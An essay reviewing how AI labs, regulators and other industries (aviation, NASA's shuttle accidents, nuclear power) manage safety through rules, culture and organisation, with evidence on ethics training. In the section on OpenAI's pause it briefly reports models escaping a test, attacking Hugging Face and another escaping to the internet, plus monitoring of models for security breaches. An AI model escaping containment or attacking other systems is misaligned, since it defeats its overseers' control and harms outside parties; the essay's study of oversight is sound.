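The European Union's AI Act reaches further. It applies to companies that have used 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold, to train a model they offer in the EU. A company can comply by signing a Code of Practice, as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have done. Meta declined and has to show by other means that it meets the Act's requirements. Signatories must report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days and must normally have independent evaluators test each new frontier model. The Code recommends giving evaluators at least twenty business days with the model before release, far longer than Irregular's usual turnaround. Kodama and Chen wrote that enforcement would start in August 2026.

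Measure 8.3 of the Code is about promoting "a healthy risk culture". Signatories must let staff challenge decisions about risk, maintain channels for raising concerns, and give risk assessors enough independence and the right incentives to estimate risk correctly. They must also remind workers of the whistleblower protection policy every year. An inspector can check whether a company sent that reminder more easily than whether a junior researcher feels able to contradict a vice-president, but the measure at least gives the researcher a rule to cite. It also weakens the contrast between forming people and writing rules, because it is a rule about the conditions in which people are formed.

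In mid-September 2026, Washington still had only drafts and bills on AI, though there were dozens of them (Bullis, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*, 2026). In June, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan published a draft that would block state laws on AI development for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). In exchange, auditors would examine the leading labs twice a year. House Democrats rejected the draft within hours (Tech Times, *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years*, 2026). A Senate draft from September would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). The power to block a model would be much stronger than a fine, but the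 draft would also override state AI laws, so a weakened version could leave the country with weaker rules than California has now.

### How twelve companies scored

A law that makes companies keep their promises does little if the promises are weak. Stelling and colleagues, most of whom work at the non-profit SaferAI, checked what the twelve published frameworks commit each company to. They took 65 criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and scored every company on each one from 0% (no mention) to 100% (exemplary). Vague wording such as "we may consider" scored lower than firm commitments. Two researchers did the initial scoring and two others reviewed it.

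The best overall score was Anthropic's 34%, the worst was Cohere's 8%, and the median was 18%. The standard was deliberately demanding, and AI companies have had only a few years to develop what airlines developed over decades. But a company that copied the best provision on each point from its competitors would have scored 54%, so most companies could have promised much more without devising new provisions.

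On risk culture, eight of the twelve companies scored 10% or lower. NVIDIA came first with 75%, for building awareness of risk into engineers' daily work and holding regular safety drills. On speak-up culture, Anthropic and G42, an Emirati company, received 90%, and Microsoft and xAI received 75%. Nearly all the others scored 10% or lower. OpenAI received 25% because it had a whistleblowing policy but made no promise against retaliation.

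These scores measure documents, so a lab could have an excellent culture and score badly because it never mentioned it. A lab can also fail to do what its document promises. Stelling and colleagues give the example of xAI, which promised in its framework to share evaluation results, then released its Grok 4 model without the usual report on them. The low scores for risk culture therefore show that most of the companies had promised almost nothing about it that a regulator could hold them to, not that their culture is bad. SaferAI had also helped to write one of the frameworks, G42's, which came third overall.

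### Rules that companies write for themselves

A company can change the rules it sets for itself. xAI's draft framework contained specific capability thresholds. In July 2025 the company released Grok 4, which exceeded the draft's thresholds on tests of hacking ability. In August it published a final version of the framework without the thresholds. Stelling and colleagues don't claim to know why xAI removed them, and without a published explanation outsiders can't tell whether the change was a sensible correction or a retreat.

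Anthropic loosened a better-known promise in February 2026, with version 3 of its Responsible Scaling Policy. The previous version committed the company to pausing the training of more capable models if it could not put the required safeguards in place. Version 3 dropped the commitment to pause regardless of what rivals were doing, though it added regular public reports on risk. Anthropic argued that if one developer stopped while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

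Anthropic's founders were worried about the dangers of AI, and the company has hired many others who share the worry. If the character of its staff could hold any lab to a promise that put it at a competitive disadvantage, one would expect that lab to be Anthropic. A critic might say the company lost its nerve and a defender that it saw the situation clearly, but either way, a promise it made alone did not survive competition, as the table predicts.

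SB 53 would not necessarily have prevented Anthropic from dropping its promise. The law lets a company change its framework as long as it publishes the change and a justification. Anthropic had also published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025, so California may never have been able to enforce the promise.

### OpenAI's pause

In August 2026, one of OpenAI's own rules may have slowed the company down. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines a "Critical" level of hacking ability, which a model reaches if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help. Under the framework, OpenAI must "halt further development" at that level until it has specified adequate safeguards.

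On August 7, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra, an unreleased model, had reached this level. It had concluded this the night before, according to its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). It paused work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company would slow development until the right safeguards were ready, "as required by" its framework.

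Eleven days later, OpenAI disclosed a broader slowdown in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It said it had paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns by trial and reward, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and that its largest planned run was still on hold. It attributed the slowdown to the evidence about Astra and to the July incident in which other OpenAI models had escaped from a test and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

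The timing and the company's language suggest that the framework mattered. It gave staff a threshold to test against, a name for what they had found and a prescribed response. But OpenAI paused only some of its work on Astra and continued training and tests that met the new requirements. That was consistent with the framework only if the company had by then specified adequate safeguards, or if a finding of "cannot rule out" does not count as reaching the level. OpenAI's leaders decide such questions, and they can overrule the internal group that advises them. A company with no framework might also have paused after its models attacked another business.

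Some people doubted that safety was the reason for the pause. 刘 quoted online commenters who wondered whether other labs would start citing safety to explain training runs that had gone badly, since outsiders can hardly tell the difference. OpenAI's account describes real burdens, such as new monitoring that uses about a fifth as much computing power as the models it monitors. But nobody outside the company could confirm that it had met its own standard before resuming.

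The company also announced in August that it would revise the framework (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). It stopped training its top models again on September 20, after another model escaped to the internet, according to *OpenAI pauses training of its 'most capable models'* (SnipVote, 2026), a digest of a report in The Verge. If the digest is right, the company was willing to stop more than once, but the safeguards it added in August were not enough.

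### Boeing and self-certification

Companies can also end up controlling the government rules meant to restrain them. In October 2018 and March 2019, two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed and killed 346 people. On both flights, software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because of faulty sensor data. Boeing had added MCAS because the plane's larger engines changed how an old design handled. Designing a new plane would have taken longer, and Airbus had already announced a competitor. During development, Boeing made MCAS more powerful and let it rely on a single sensor, and each time someone assessed the change as acceptable.

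The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had decades of experience and extensive rules. But Boeing employees, acting as the FAA's authorised representatives, did much of the safety analysis that the FAA was supposed to oversee. Barkett and colleagues cite a congressional investigation which found that FAA managers had overruled FAA engineers who raised concerns.

Barkett and colleagues see the same arrangement in AI, where the labs write the safety policies, run the tests and decide whether they have passed. The labs have more freedom than Boeing had in one respect, because Boeing's employees were certifying the plane against government-written standards. The FAA had an understandable reason to delegate, since the people who build a plane know it best. AI regulators will be even more tempted to delegate, because so much of the expertise is inside the labs.

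The obvious remedy is outside evaluators who don't depend on the companies. Barkett and colleagues recommend funding them from other sources and letting them publish what they find, much as the US National Transportation Safety Board publishes its investigations of crashes. But in the twelve-company assessment, every company scored 0% on promising to let outside evaluators report without interference.

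The 737 MAX case shows why regulators need both the ability and the will to check the work themselves. It is weaker evidence against regulation in general, because commercial flying is extremely safe, partly thanks to decades of enforced rules.

### The trouble with ticking boxes

Mittelstadt, who wanted more enforcement, cited a meta-analysis which found that codes of ethics reduce unethical behaviour when an organisation builds them into its culture and actively enforces them. He conceded much of the usual objection to rules, which is that people follow them without thinking. He cited research showing that professionals often treat a code as a checklist, and a study in which the code of the Association for Computing Machinery had little effect on software engineers' decisions. The meta-analysis makes this a better objection to unenforced codes than to rules in general.

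Barkett and colleagues take the objection further, arguing that if organisations can drift while completing every safety process, adding more processes is unlikely to be enough. The 737 MAX partly supports this argument. Certifying the plane as a variant of the old 737 spared airlines expensive simulator training for their pilots, so the rules gave Boeing a reason to keep the old design and patch it.

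The value of a checklist depends largely on its questions. People can answer yes to "Have you considered the risks?" without thinking. "Is the test network disconnected from the internet?" has a right answer, which a second person can verify in a few minutes. An engineer who tests the connection makes everyone safer, even if they find the checklist boring. Most frameworks have too few questions of this kind. No company scored above 10% for setting a measurable standard for its safeguards against misuse, such as a limit on the share of attempts to trick a model that succeed.

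Rules can also determine what happens when people are unsure or inattentive. Under OpenAI's new monitoring system, an alarm about a likely breach of a critical security boundary goes to the safety, security and research teams. If they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they are expected to pause the activity. The default when in doubt is therefore to pause, whereas in many organisations it is to carry on. The system still depends on the teams' judgement, because someone can wrongly dismiss an alarm, as Anthropic's reviewers did with flagged training tasks.

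Rules work least well in situations that nobody foresaw, which is where the case for forming people is strongest. All twelve companies scored 10% or lower on having a process for discovering new kinds of risk before release. A law could require labs to pay people to look for such risks and protect those people's time and independence, but it could not specify what they should look for.

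## The case for changing the organisation

A third group thinks both sides of this argument overlook the organisation. Good people can follow good rules and still cause a disaster if they have too much to do, report to someone with a deadline, or lack the authority to stop the work. Most of the evidence comes from accidents in other industries, above all the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart 73 seconds after launch on January 28, 1986, killing its seven astronauts.

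### How the limits moved before Challenger

Two rubber O-rings, a primary and a backup, sealed each joint between the steel segments of the shuttle's booster rockets. The designers did not expect hot gas to touch either ring. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident traced how that expectation changed at NASA and at Morton Thiokol, which built the boosters.

| Date | What engineers found | How managers responded |
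|---|---|---|
| 1977 | In a pressure test, the joint opened when it should have tightened | Thiokol expected no significant problem. NASA engineers called the design unacceptable in two memos, and no reply has turned up |
| November 1981 | Gas had eaten 0.053 inches into a primary ring | Nobody raised it at the top-level review before the next flight |
| December 1982 | The backup ring might not seal once the joint had opened | NASA reclassified the joint as having no backup, then waived its own requirement for one |
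| February 1984 | Gas had eroded the primary rings in two joints | Thiokol calculated that erosion could not exceed 0.090 inches, and a ring missing 0.095 inches had sealed in the laboratory. NASA accepted some erosion |
| January 1985 | After the coldest launch so far, at 53°F, a backup ring showed heat damage for the first time | Thiokol called the condition "not desirable but … acceptable" |
| April 1985 | A primary ring had lost 0.171 inches and never sealed, and gas had eroded its backup | A NASA project manager imposed a formal constraint on launches, then waived it for the next six flights |

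Each response made some sense given the one before. In 1981 any erosion contradicted the design. By 1984 erosion was acceptable up to a calculated maximum, about 5% below what a ring had survived in the laboratory. When a ring lost nearly twice that maximum, engineers concluded that a leak test had missed a bad seal. They raised the test pressure, and the flights continued. They were now comparing new damage with damage they had already accepted, rather than with the original design. The physicist Richard Feynman, who sat on the commission, called this "a kind of Russian roulette", in which each safe return seemed to lower the risk of the next flight.

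The leak test, itself a safety check, was causing much of the damage that everyone was getting used to. Technicians blew air into the joint to check that the rings sealed, and the air left holes in the protective putty through which hot gas could reach the rings. As NASA raised the test pressure, the share of flights with damage in one type of joint rose from 12% to 56% and then to 88%. Engineers at both organisations knew about the connection but accepted it because they wanted to be sure that the rings sealed.

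### The burden of proof

On the afternoon before the launch, Thiokol's engineers heard that the temperature in Florida might fall to 18°F overnight. One of them, Roger Boisjoly, had inspected the boosters from the 53°F launch, and he recalls in *Telecon Meeting* that the memory drove him to argue against launching at anything colder. He and his colleagues persuaded Robert Lund, the vice-president for engineering, and that evening Thiokol advised NASA to wait.

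NASA's managers challenged the evidence with some reason, since gas had also leaked past the rings on a flight at 75°F. Thiokol's staff left the call to confer, and a senior manager told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. According to the Online Ethics Center, Lund then reversed his advice under pressure from both NASA and his own company. He later testified that contractors had always had to prove to NASA that they were ready to fly, but that night Thiokol had to prove that it was not ready and could not do so.

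Better evidence was available. All four launches at 63°F or below had damaged the rings, compared with three of the twenty at 66°F or above. But the managers looked only at the flights with damage, which showed no pattern, and nobody had compared them with the undamaged ones. Stanley Reinartz, a NASA manager on the call, also decided not to pass the engineers' concern on to the officials with the final say. The Presidential Commission thought those officials would very probably have postponed the launch if they had known all the facts.

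### Mistake or misconduct

The commission's report gave many readers the impression that managers had knowingly broken rules to keep to a schedule. Diane Vaughan began her research expecting to find the same. But in *Theorizing disaster* (2004), she explains that she checked the three most controversial alleged violations against NASA's own procedures and found that all three complied. A waiver, for example, was an official procedure with forms and signatures, though the word suggests evasion. She then reconstructed nearly a decade of decisions from an archive of more than 122,000 pages and concluded that the cause was "mistake, not misconduct".

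The commission did find that launch constraints had not been reported to a higher level of management, as required. Even if this was a real breach, it cannot explain why people had accepted worsening damage for years beforehand.

Vaughan's later chapter, *System Effects*, describes why the danger was hard to see. The signals were mixed, because a flight with damage often came before one with less or none. Some were weak, because they came from conditions that people thought unlikely to recur, such as the record cold of January 1985. Others became routine through repetition. Vaughan traces all this to a *culture of production*, in which budgets and schedules left no time to study a problem that the shuttle seemed to tolerate. NASA did stop flights for dangers it considered clear, such as a cracked fuel duct. Its staff also believed that by following all the rules they had done everything possible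 for safety.

The Challenger case is awkward for people who favour rules and for people who favour formation. Following the rules made the staff more confident than they should have been. Boisjoly had the technical judgement and courage that formation is meant to produce, but he lost the argument because he had no power to stop the launch.

Defenders of rules and defenders of character can both reply. A rule against launching outside the tested temperature range would have kept *Challenger* on the ground, provided no project manager could waive it. So would a vice-president with more of Boisjoly's fortitude. The case for changing the organisation is therefore stronger against rules that people under pressure can waive, and against relying on the character of people without authority, than against rules and character in general.

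### Columbia and the remedies that failed

The stronger evidence for the organisational view is the loss of a second shuttle, *Columbia*, in 2003. After *Challenger*, NASA had transferred or retired the managers responsible and brought astronauts, who had the most to lose, into management. It had also rewritten its procedures to record every anomaly and let engineers attend every level of review. Seven more astronauts still died, after a piece of insulating foam struck *Columbia*'s wing during launch. Foam had been hitting the shuttle since its first flight in 1981, and NASA had classed the damage as a maintenance problem. Vaughan, who worked for the board that investigated the accident, found the same pattern as before, even though most of the people had changed and the written procedures had improved.

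NASA had only partly adopted one structural remedy the commission had asked for, a safety office with its own money and direct authority over safety staff throughout the agency. NASA created the office, but each space centre kept its own safety organisation, funded by the activities it was supposed to check. Later budget cuts reduced the safety staff again.

That fits the organisational view well, but it doesn't prove that a fully independent office would have saved *Columbia*. The shuttle flew 87 times between the two accidents, compared with 24 before the first, so the other reforms may have prevented some accidents. Vaughan points out that avoided accidents tend not to be counted. NASA also wasn't free to reorganise as it liked, because the White House and Congress set its goals and its budget.

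Some people at NASA still found the organisational explanation hard to accept. After Vaughan gave a talk at headquarters, two administrators noted that an engineer in each case had pushed hard to prevent the accident and then backed down when managers resisted. They asked her why NASA couldn't simply replace those engineers.

### Practices need institutions

MacIntyre, whose account of practices supports much of the case for formation, distinguished practices in *After Virtue* from the *institutions* that house them, as a chess club houses chess or a hospital houses medicine. Institutions have to deal in money, power and status, because no practice survives for long without them. But these goods are external to the practice, and an institution can corrupt the practice by pursuing them. Spaceflight, for example, needed NASA, which in turn needed Congress to keep funding it.

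In The New Atlantis' *Making Coders Moral Is Not a Good Enough Answer to AI Ethics*, Brian Boyd agrees with Burbidge that AI ethics should start with the people who write the code, but calls virtuous computer scientists "necessary but insufficient". Burbidge does not explain who would employ his philosophically trained programmers. Boyd's example is OpenAI, which began as an idealistic non-profit. He argues that as it became more commercial, it pushed out many of the programmers who held to the original ideal. He wants companies that pursue profit only so far as it results from helping people to flourish.

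Boyd's criticism is better than his remedy. He doesn't explain how a company that gives up profits on principle would survive, since it would still have to raise money and compete with companies that don't. Burbidge could also reply that, for MacIntyre, practices can resist the corrupting power of institutions only if their members have the virtues, so a better company structure would not remove the need for virtue.

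### Four mechanisms in AI labs

Barkett and colleagues take four mechanisms from research on organisational failure and argue that AI labs show all of them at once. *Production pressure* makes safety work look like an obstacle, until people who want to wait have to prove their case, as Thiokol's engineers had to. The paper cites competition among labs and between the United States and China, but relies largely on theoretical writing about an AI race to show how this competition affects safety work. *False assurance from prior success* means treating the absence of disaster as proof of safety. The evidence for this mechanism is better, because models have often passed standard tests and then behaved badly in ways the tests were not designed to detect.

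*Structural secrecy* is Vaughan's term for how division of labour and hierarchy keep people from learning how serious a problem is, even when nobody is hiding it. At NASA, senior reviewers knew about the O-rings but depended on the project's engineers to interpret the damage. Barkett and colleagues see something similar in labs where safety researchers, product teams and executives have different information and incentives. They cite safety researchers who resigned in public, which is suggestive, although people who resign are not a random sample of staff. The last mechanism is the *erosion of independent oversight*, as in the certification of the 737 MAX. For AI, "erosion" may be the wrong word, because outside oversight of labs has mostly grown from almost nothing.

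Their recommendations follow from these mechanisms:

- Safety teams should report through a separate chain of command, with power to stop a release that managers under pressure to ship cannot override.
- Managers should answer every formal safety objection in writing, and the objection should also go to someone outside their chain of command.
- Before a release, staff should imagine that it has failed and work out which decisions led there, an exercise called a *pre-mortem*.
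- A model should move to each wider stage of release only when there is positive evidence that it is safe.
- Staff should be able to report incidents anonymously and without blame, as American pilots do.

Several of these are rules, but they cover who has authority and who must prove what. Some would have mattered in January 1986. For instance, a written objection sent outside the project would have reached someone other than Reinartz.

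Barkett and colleagues admit that their paper is conceptual and offers no "smoking gun". AI failures are harder to measure than a burnt O-ring, and labs are much more aware of their own risks than NASA or Boeing were. Changes to a lab's safety policy could also be signs of either drift or learning. To tell the two apart, they suggest checking whether the changes follow new information about safety, which would indicate learning, or competitors' moves, which would indicate drift.

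In August 2026, OpenAI slowed its training after alarming results from its own models, which looks like learning. In February that year, Anthropic dropped its unconditional promise to pause and cited rivals' behaviour as a reason, which fits the pattern of drift. But Anthropic argued for the change in public, whereas the people at NASA did not notice that their standard had moved. Two cases are too few to settle anything, and it would help to code every revision of every lab's policy as learning or drift.

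### Culture is not an operating system

After the *Columbia* accident, NASA tried to change its culture but left its schedules, budgets and distribution of power as they were. It gave contractors a few weeks to submit proposals, wanted data on its culture within six months, and expected a transformed culture within 36. Vaughan remarked that the hurry was itself an example of the culture NASA was trying to change. The winning firm surveyed staff, 40% of whom responded, then trained managers to listen and encouraged engineers to speak up.

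Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC*, warn AI companies against the same error. Following the sociologist Susan Silbey, they write that engineers tend to treat culture like an operating system they can install. In their view, culture affects which actions seem possible and legitimate, such as a junior pilot overruling a captain. The junior pilot's success depends on whether the airline has already decided to accept a delay or another loss in such cases. They make a similar point about appointing an official critic. In experiments on group decisions, a devil's advocate had little effect when colleagues knew the dissent was only a role.

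Supporters of changing the organisation take their most useful example from the software industry. Teams that keep large websites running often have an *error budget*, an agreed amount of failure for each period. When a service has used up its budget, the team stops launching new features until it is reliable again. Leaders can override this, but they have to explain themselves afterwards. An engineer who wants to delay a launch doesn't have to argue the case from scratch each time, as Boisjoly did.

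An error budget works partly because customers notice at once when a website is down. A lab could set a similar limit on, say, unexplained security alarms, but a model's most serious faults might not show up in any count until it was too late.

### Three Mile Island and the nuclear institute

The American nuclear industry is the best example of a deliberate attempt to build a safety culture. On March 28, 1979, a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. The operators misread the confusing signals in the control room and cut back the emergency cooling water, and part of the reactor core melted. Eighteen months earlier, the same kind of valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. Operators there had made the same mistake, but the reactor was running at low power and wasn't seriously damaged. An engineer at the company that designed both reactors had written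 memos about the incident, but no warning reached the operators at Three Mile Island.

Within the year, the utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which every company running an American nuclear plant joined. It works in several ways:

1. Every two years or so, a team that includes staff from other utilities spends about two weeks inspecting a plant.
2. INPO rates the plant from 1 (best) to 5. It keeps the ratings from the public but shares them among the chief executives, who meet every year and learn whose plants are doing badly.
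3. It runs an academy, and a separate board accredits each plant's training programmes and can put them on probation.
4. The industry's mutual insurer requires membership and takes the ratings into account when it sets premiums.

Behind INPO stands the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), a government agency that can shut a plant down.

American reactors have run much more reliably since then. In 1980 the average reactor had about seven unplanned automatic shutdowns a year, and by the late 1990s it had fewer than one. Reactors went from producing less than 60% of their possible output to about 90%. No American power reactor has melted down since. But INPO can't be credited with all of this improvement, because the NRC also imposed many new requirements after 1979, and deregulation later gave owners a strong financial reason to keep plants running. Every company joined INPO, so there are no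 non-members to compare with.

INPO's training was fairly pure formation, and many of its early leaders came from the US Navy's nuclear programme, which was famous for it. Pressure mattered most clearly at Peach Bottom, another Pennsylvania plant. *Hostages of Each Other* (Joseph Rees, 1994), the main study of INPO, describes how INPO criticised the plant's management for years with little result. In March 1987 the NRC shut the plant down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO's president then sent the owner's board a damning assessment of its executives, and the company's leaders left soon afterwards. Persuasion by peers seems to have worked on most companies, but the worst one changed only when the government closed its plant. Roughly speaking, INPO formed the operators and put pressure on the executives, who had the money and authority to change things.

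Even together, INPO and the NRC missed a serious danger. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant found that leaking acid had eaten through about six inches of steel in the reactor's lid, leaving a thin steel lining to hold in the pressure. Both organisations had been inspecting the plant for years, and the NRC had recently let the owner postpone shutting down for the inspection that revealed the damage.

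Labs would find INPO hard to copy. In the 1980s most utilities had regional monopolies, so they lost little by showing each other their failures, whereas AI labs compete for the same customers and guard their methods closely. An accident at one nuclear plant could also have closed all the others. Kroll and colleagues note that industries such as nuclear power and aviation changed when companies saw that their survival depended on safety, and that technology companies have recognised this only unevenly.

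### Does safety climate predict accidents?

INPO changed too many things at once to show that culture made the difference. Research on safety climate offers a more direct test, because it can compare what staff say in surveys with what happens to them later. In 2006 the psychologist Sharon Clarke pooled 32 studies and found only a weak link between climate and accidents, though the link was more dependable in studies that measured climate first and accidents afterwards. A larger meta-analysis by Michael Christian and colleagues in 2009 compared personal characteristics with features of the workplace, and found that the climate of the work group had the strongest association with accidents and injuries of the factors it examined. This favours the organisational view.

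Injuries could also be causing the low ratings, since people who have just seen a colleague hurt may well rate their employer lower. Jeremy Beus and colleagues tested this in 2010 and found that injuries predicted later safety climate better than climate predicted later injuries. Within the surveys, the most reliable predictor of injuries was whether staff thought managers were committed to safety.

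Experiments can separate cause from effect, and Dov Zohar, who introduced the measure, ran some of the best. In a study published in 2002, he and his assistants regularly asked workers at a maintenance centre for heavy equipment about recent conversations with their supervisors. Each week, supervisors in the experimental groups learned how often they had talked to their workers about safety, and their own managers saw the figures too. The supervisors began to talk about safety more often, minor injuries fell, more workers wore earplugs, and climate scores rose, with no similar changes in the control groups. In 2014 Zohar and Tal Polachek reported a randomised trial at a manufacturing company, in which climate and safe behaviour also improved after supervisors received two sessions of individual feedback on the messages they were giving their workers.

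The supervisors changed what they talked about, and nobody lectured the workers or rewrote the safety rules. The supervisors probably changed in part because their managers were watching, so the method combined example with pressure. A lab could copy it with few resources.

But these studies counted small injuries and everyday behaviour, which may have little to do with disasters. BP's refinery in Texas City had a low rate of personal injuries before an explosion killed 15 people there in 2005, and investigators found that BP had taken the low rate as a sign that the plant was safe. An AI lab has few physical injuries to count, so it would have to use something like unreported test failures or wrongly dismissed alarms, and nobody has shown that climate surveys predict those.

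### Culture as a label after the fact

Critics of the idea of safety culture suspect that it explains accidents only in hindsight. In their view, investigators conclude after a disaster that the safety culture was bad, and offer the disaster as the main evidence. The term came into use this way, after Chernobyl. The *Columbia* investigators criticised the same "can-do" attitude that had earned NASA admiration when it was landing people on the Moon. Barkett and colleagues concede a version of this problem when they write that the full evidence for drift exists only after the failure.

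Vaughan's account of *Challenger* is less open to the charge of hindsight than most, because she worked from documents written before the accident and tried to work out how the people who wrote them understood the evidence at the time. But she still chose the case because of how it ended, and nobody has written at similar length about an organisation that drifted just as far without coming to harm.

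Researchers can avoid hindsight by judging a culture before an incident occurs. Vaughan proposed that organisations let trained outside observers spend long periods among their staff, and replace them every year before they start to see things as the insiders do. If such observers worked in several labs and recorded which teams they thought were drifting towards unsafe practice, their judgments could be checked against later incidents.

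## Does teaching ethics change what people do?

An ethics course is often the first thing a university or company tries when it wants people to behave better. It costs less than redesigning an organisation, and nobody has to give up power. It is also the easiest part of formation to test, because researchers can teach half a group and compare it with the other half. Researchers have evaluated well over a hundred ethics courses, but rarely checked whether anyone behaved differently afterwards.

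Most evaluations measured something easier. The usual measures form a ladder, with each rung closer to behaviour than the one before it:

| Rung | How researchers measure it | What it might look like in an AI lab |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | A test on rules and standards | An engineer knows that the test network must be offline |
| Moral reasoning | Scored answers to dilemmas | The engineer can explain why this matters more than a deadline |
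| Stated intentions and values | Questionnaires | The engineer says they would always check |
| Conduct | Records of what people did | The logs show that the engineer checked |

Crean, Gordijn and Kearns (2024), in *Impact and Assessment of Research Integrity Teaching*, use a similar sequence of awareness, reasoning, motivation and action.

People who specialise in ethics can differ from others more in their moral views than in their behaviour. In 2014 the philosophers Eric Schwitzgebel and Joshua Rust published a survey of American professors. Among the ethicists, 60% thought it was wrong to eat the meat of mammals regularly, compared with 19% of professors outside philosophy. But 37% of the ethicists said they had eaten mammal meat at their last evening meal, not much less than the 45% of professors outside philosophy.

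Much of the older evidence is about moral reasoning. The Defining Issues Test, which the psychologist James Rest developed in the 1970s, asks people which considerations matter most in dilemmas, such as whether a man should steal a drug to save his dying wife. *Can ethics be taught?*, from the University of Texas teaching project Ethics Unwrapped, reports that Rest and Stephen Thoma reviewed 55 studies that used the test to measure the effects of teaching and found significant improvement in 25. Most of the studies therefore did not show that teaching had improved moral reasoning.

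### Engineering students

Most American engineering students study some ethics, because ABET, which accredits their degrees, expects graduates to recognise their ethical and professional responsibilities. A typical course covers the profession's codes, a little moral theory and some famous failures, often including the *Challenger* disaster. Students learn that engineers must put public safety first, and must notify the proper authority if someone overrules their judgement in a way that endangers the public.

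In *Trained to Disengage?* (2010), the sociologist Erin Cech tested whether students leave with that sense of responsibility. She analysed yearly surveys of 245 students who began engineering degrees in 2003 at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), the University of Massachusetts, Smith College and Olin College. The surveys measured stated values, not conduct. Students rated how important various things are to a successful career, from 1 (very unimportant) to 5 (very important). Between the first and third years, the average rating for understanding how people use machines fell from 4.28 to 3.55, and for understanding the consequences of technology from 4.39 to 3.94. The rating for professional and ethical responsibilities fell only from 4.31 to 4.19. By the fourth year, students also said they cared slightly less about improving society and helping people in need.

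In a later paper, *Culture of Disengagement in Engineering Education?* (2014), Cech used a sample of 326 and followed graduates for 18 months. Among those who took engineering jobs, concern for public welfare did not recover. Cech blames a professional culture in which social questions seem like a distraction from "real" engineering. Cech told IEEE Spectrum, in *Engineering Education May Leave Students Apathetic About Social Issues*, that a single ethics course may even reinforce this view because it separates ethics from the technical material.

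The decline may be the effect of a hidden curriculum. Students who thought in their first year that their programme took ethics, policy and the humanities seriously tended to keep more of their concern. The surveys can't establish that this link is causal, though Cech says it is. Students rated both the programme and their own values, and those who cared about ethics may have noticed more of it in the programme. The programme's emphasis, together with gender and college, explained only about 5% of the variation in how students changed. Cech also had no comparison group from other subjects, so the decline might be ordinary disillusionment among students who started with ratings near the top of the scale.

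The sample was unusual too, since more than half of the students in the 2014 paper attended MIT. In *Longitudinal Impact of Engineering Education on Sociopolitical Concern in a University System*, Wilson and Bowen (2025) planned to ask students Cech's questions every year from autumn 2025 at five California State University campuses, which have far more Hispanic and low-income students. Following a class from entry to graduation will take several years.

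Several computer science departments have adopted the remedy Cech prefers. In Harvard's Embedded EthiCS programme, philosophers teach short ethics modules inside technical courses, so students might discuss discrimination in the class where they learn to build a classifier. At the University of Toronto, Diane Horton and colleagues compared courses with and without such modules, and reported in 2022 that the modules increased students' interest in ethics and their confidence in dealing with it. Matthew Kopec and colleagues at Northeastern University found in 2023 that students' moral attitudes improved and that they felt better prepared for ethical problems at work. Both results are on the third rung at best. Neither team looked at the software the students later wrote, and research on scientists shows that feeling prepared is not always a good sign.

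### Research integrity courses

Funders often require scientists to take ethics courses, which cover topics such as plagiarism, authorship and the honest handling of data. These courses are the closest equivalent to what an AI lab might teach its researchers.

Early reviews were discouraging. *A Meta-Analysis of Ethics Instruction Effectiveness in the Sciences* (Antes, Murphy and colleagues, 2009) pooled 26 evaluations and reported a modest overall effect. *A meta-analytic investigation of business ethics instruction*, published the same year, reviewed 25 business school programmes and found a minimal effect on perceptions, awareness and behaviour. By 2017 the results looked better. *Are Ethics Training Programs Improving?* (Watts, Medeiros and colleagues) combined 66 studies of 106 science ethics courses, with about 10,000 participants, and concluded that the courses brought sizeable benefits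 and had improved considerably within a decade.

An average of this kind is hard to interpret because it can combine better quiz scores with better decisions. The positive averages also hide large differences between programmes, which is why *How Do We Know What Works?*, by Steele, Mulhearn and colleagues, examines how people evaluate ethics training.

*Effective Strategies for Research Integrity Training* (Katsarov, Andorno and colleagues, 2022) avoided some of this problem by analysing each kind of outcome separately. It tested eleven hypotheses about what makes a course work, using 75 effect sizes from 30 studies. People learned the most facts when they studied individually, discussed ethical standards and practised applying them, but courses that succeeded on other outcomes tended not to cover the standards at all. The best courses overall were experiential, with learners emotionally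 involved in working out how to handle a problem. Purely intellectual discussion of dilemmas, which many teachers regard as the ideal, did significantly worse.

*Academic integrity across educational levels*, a survey of students in four European countries, supports the same conclusion. It found that training given as part of practical work was generally more effective than dedicated integrity training. This fits the idea of formation quite well, since the students were learning good practice while doing the work.

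Evidence about conduct is much thinner. *What Research Institutions Can Do to Foster Research Integrity* describes the few studies of interventions as "often of poor quality, negative or both", and cites a 2016 review for Cochrane, an organisation that assesses medical evidence. The reviewers found 31 studies, 21 of them about plagiarism. Practical exercises and text-matching software generally reduced plagiarism, though not consistently. In another study, redesigning a journal's form, without any teaching, changed how truthfully researchers reported who had done what.

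The economists Thomas Dee and Brian Jacob published one of the better trials in 2012. They collected more than 1,200 papers from undergraduate courses at a selective American college. In half of the courses, chosen at random, students had to complete an online tutorial on plagiarism before handing in their work. Those students plagiarised substantially less, and the effect was largest among students with low admission test scores, who had plagiarised most. A follow-up survey suggested that the tutorial worked by teaching students what plagiarism was, not by making them more afraid of getting caught. Some misconduct therefore comes from ignorance alone, and teaching people is enough to reduce it.

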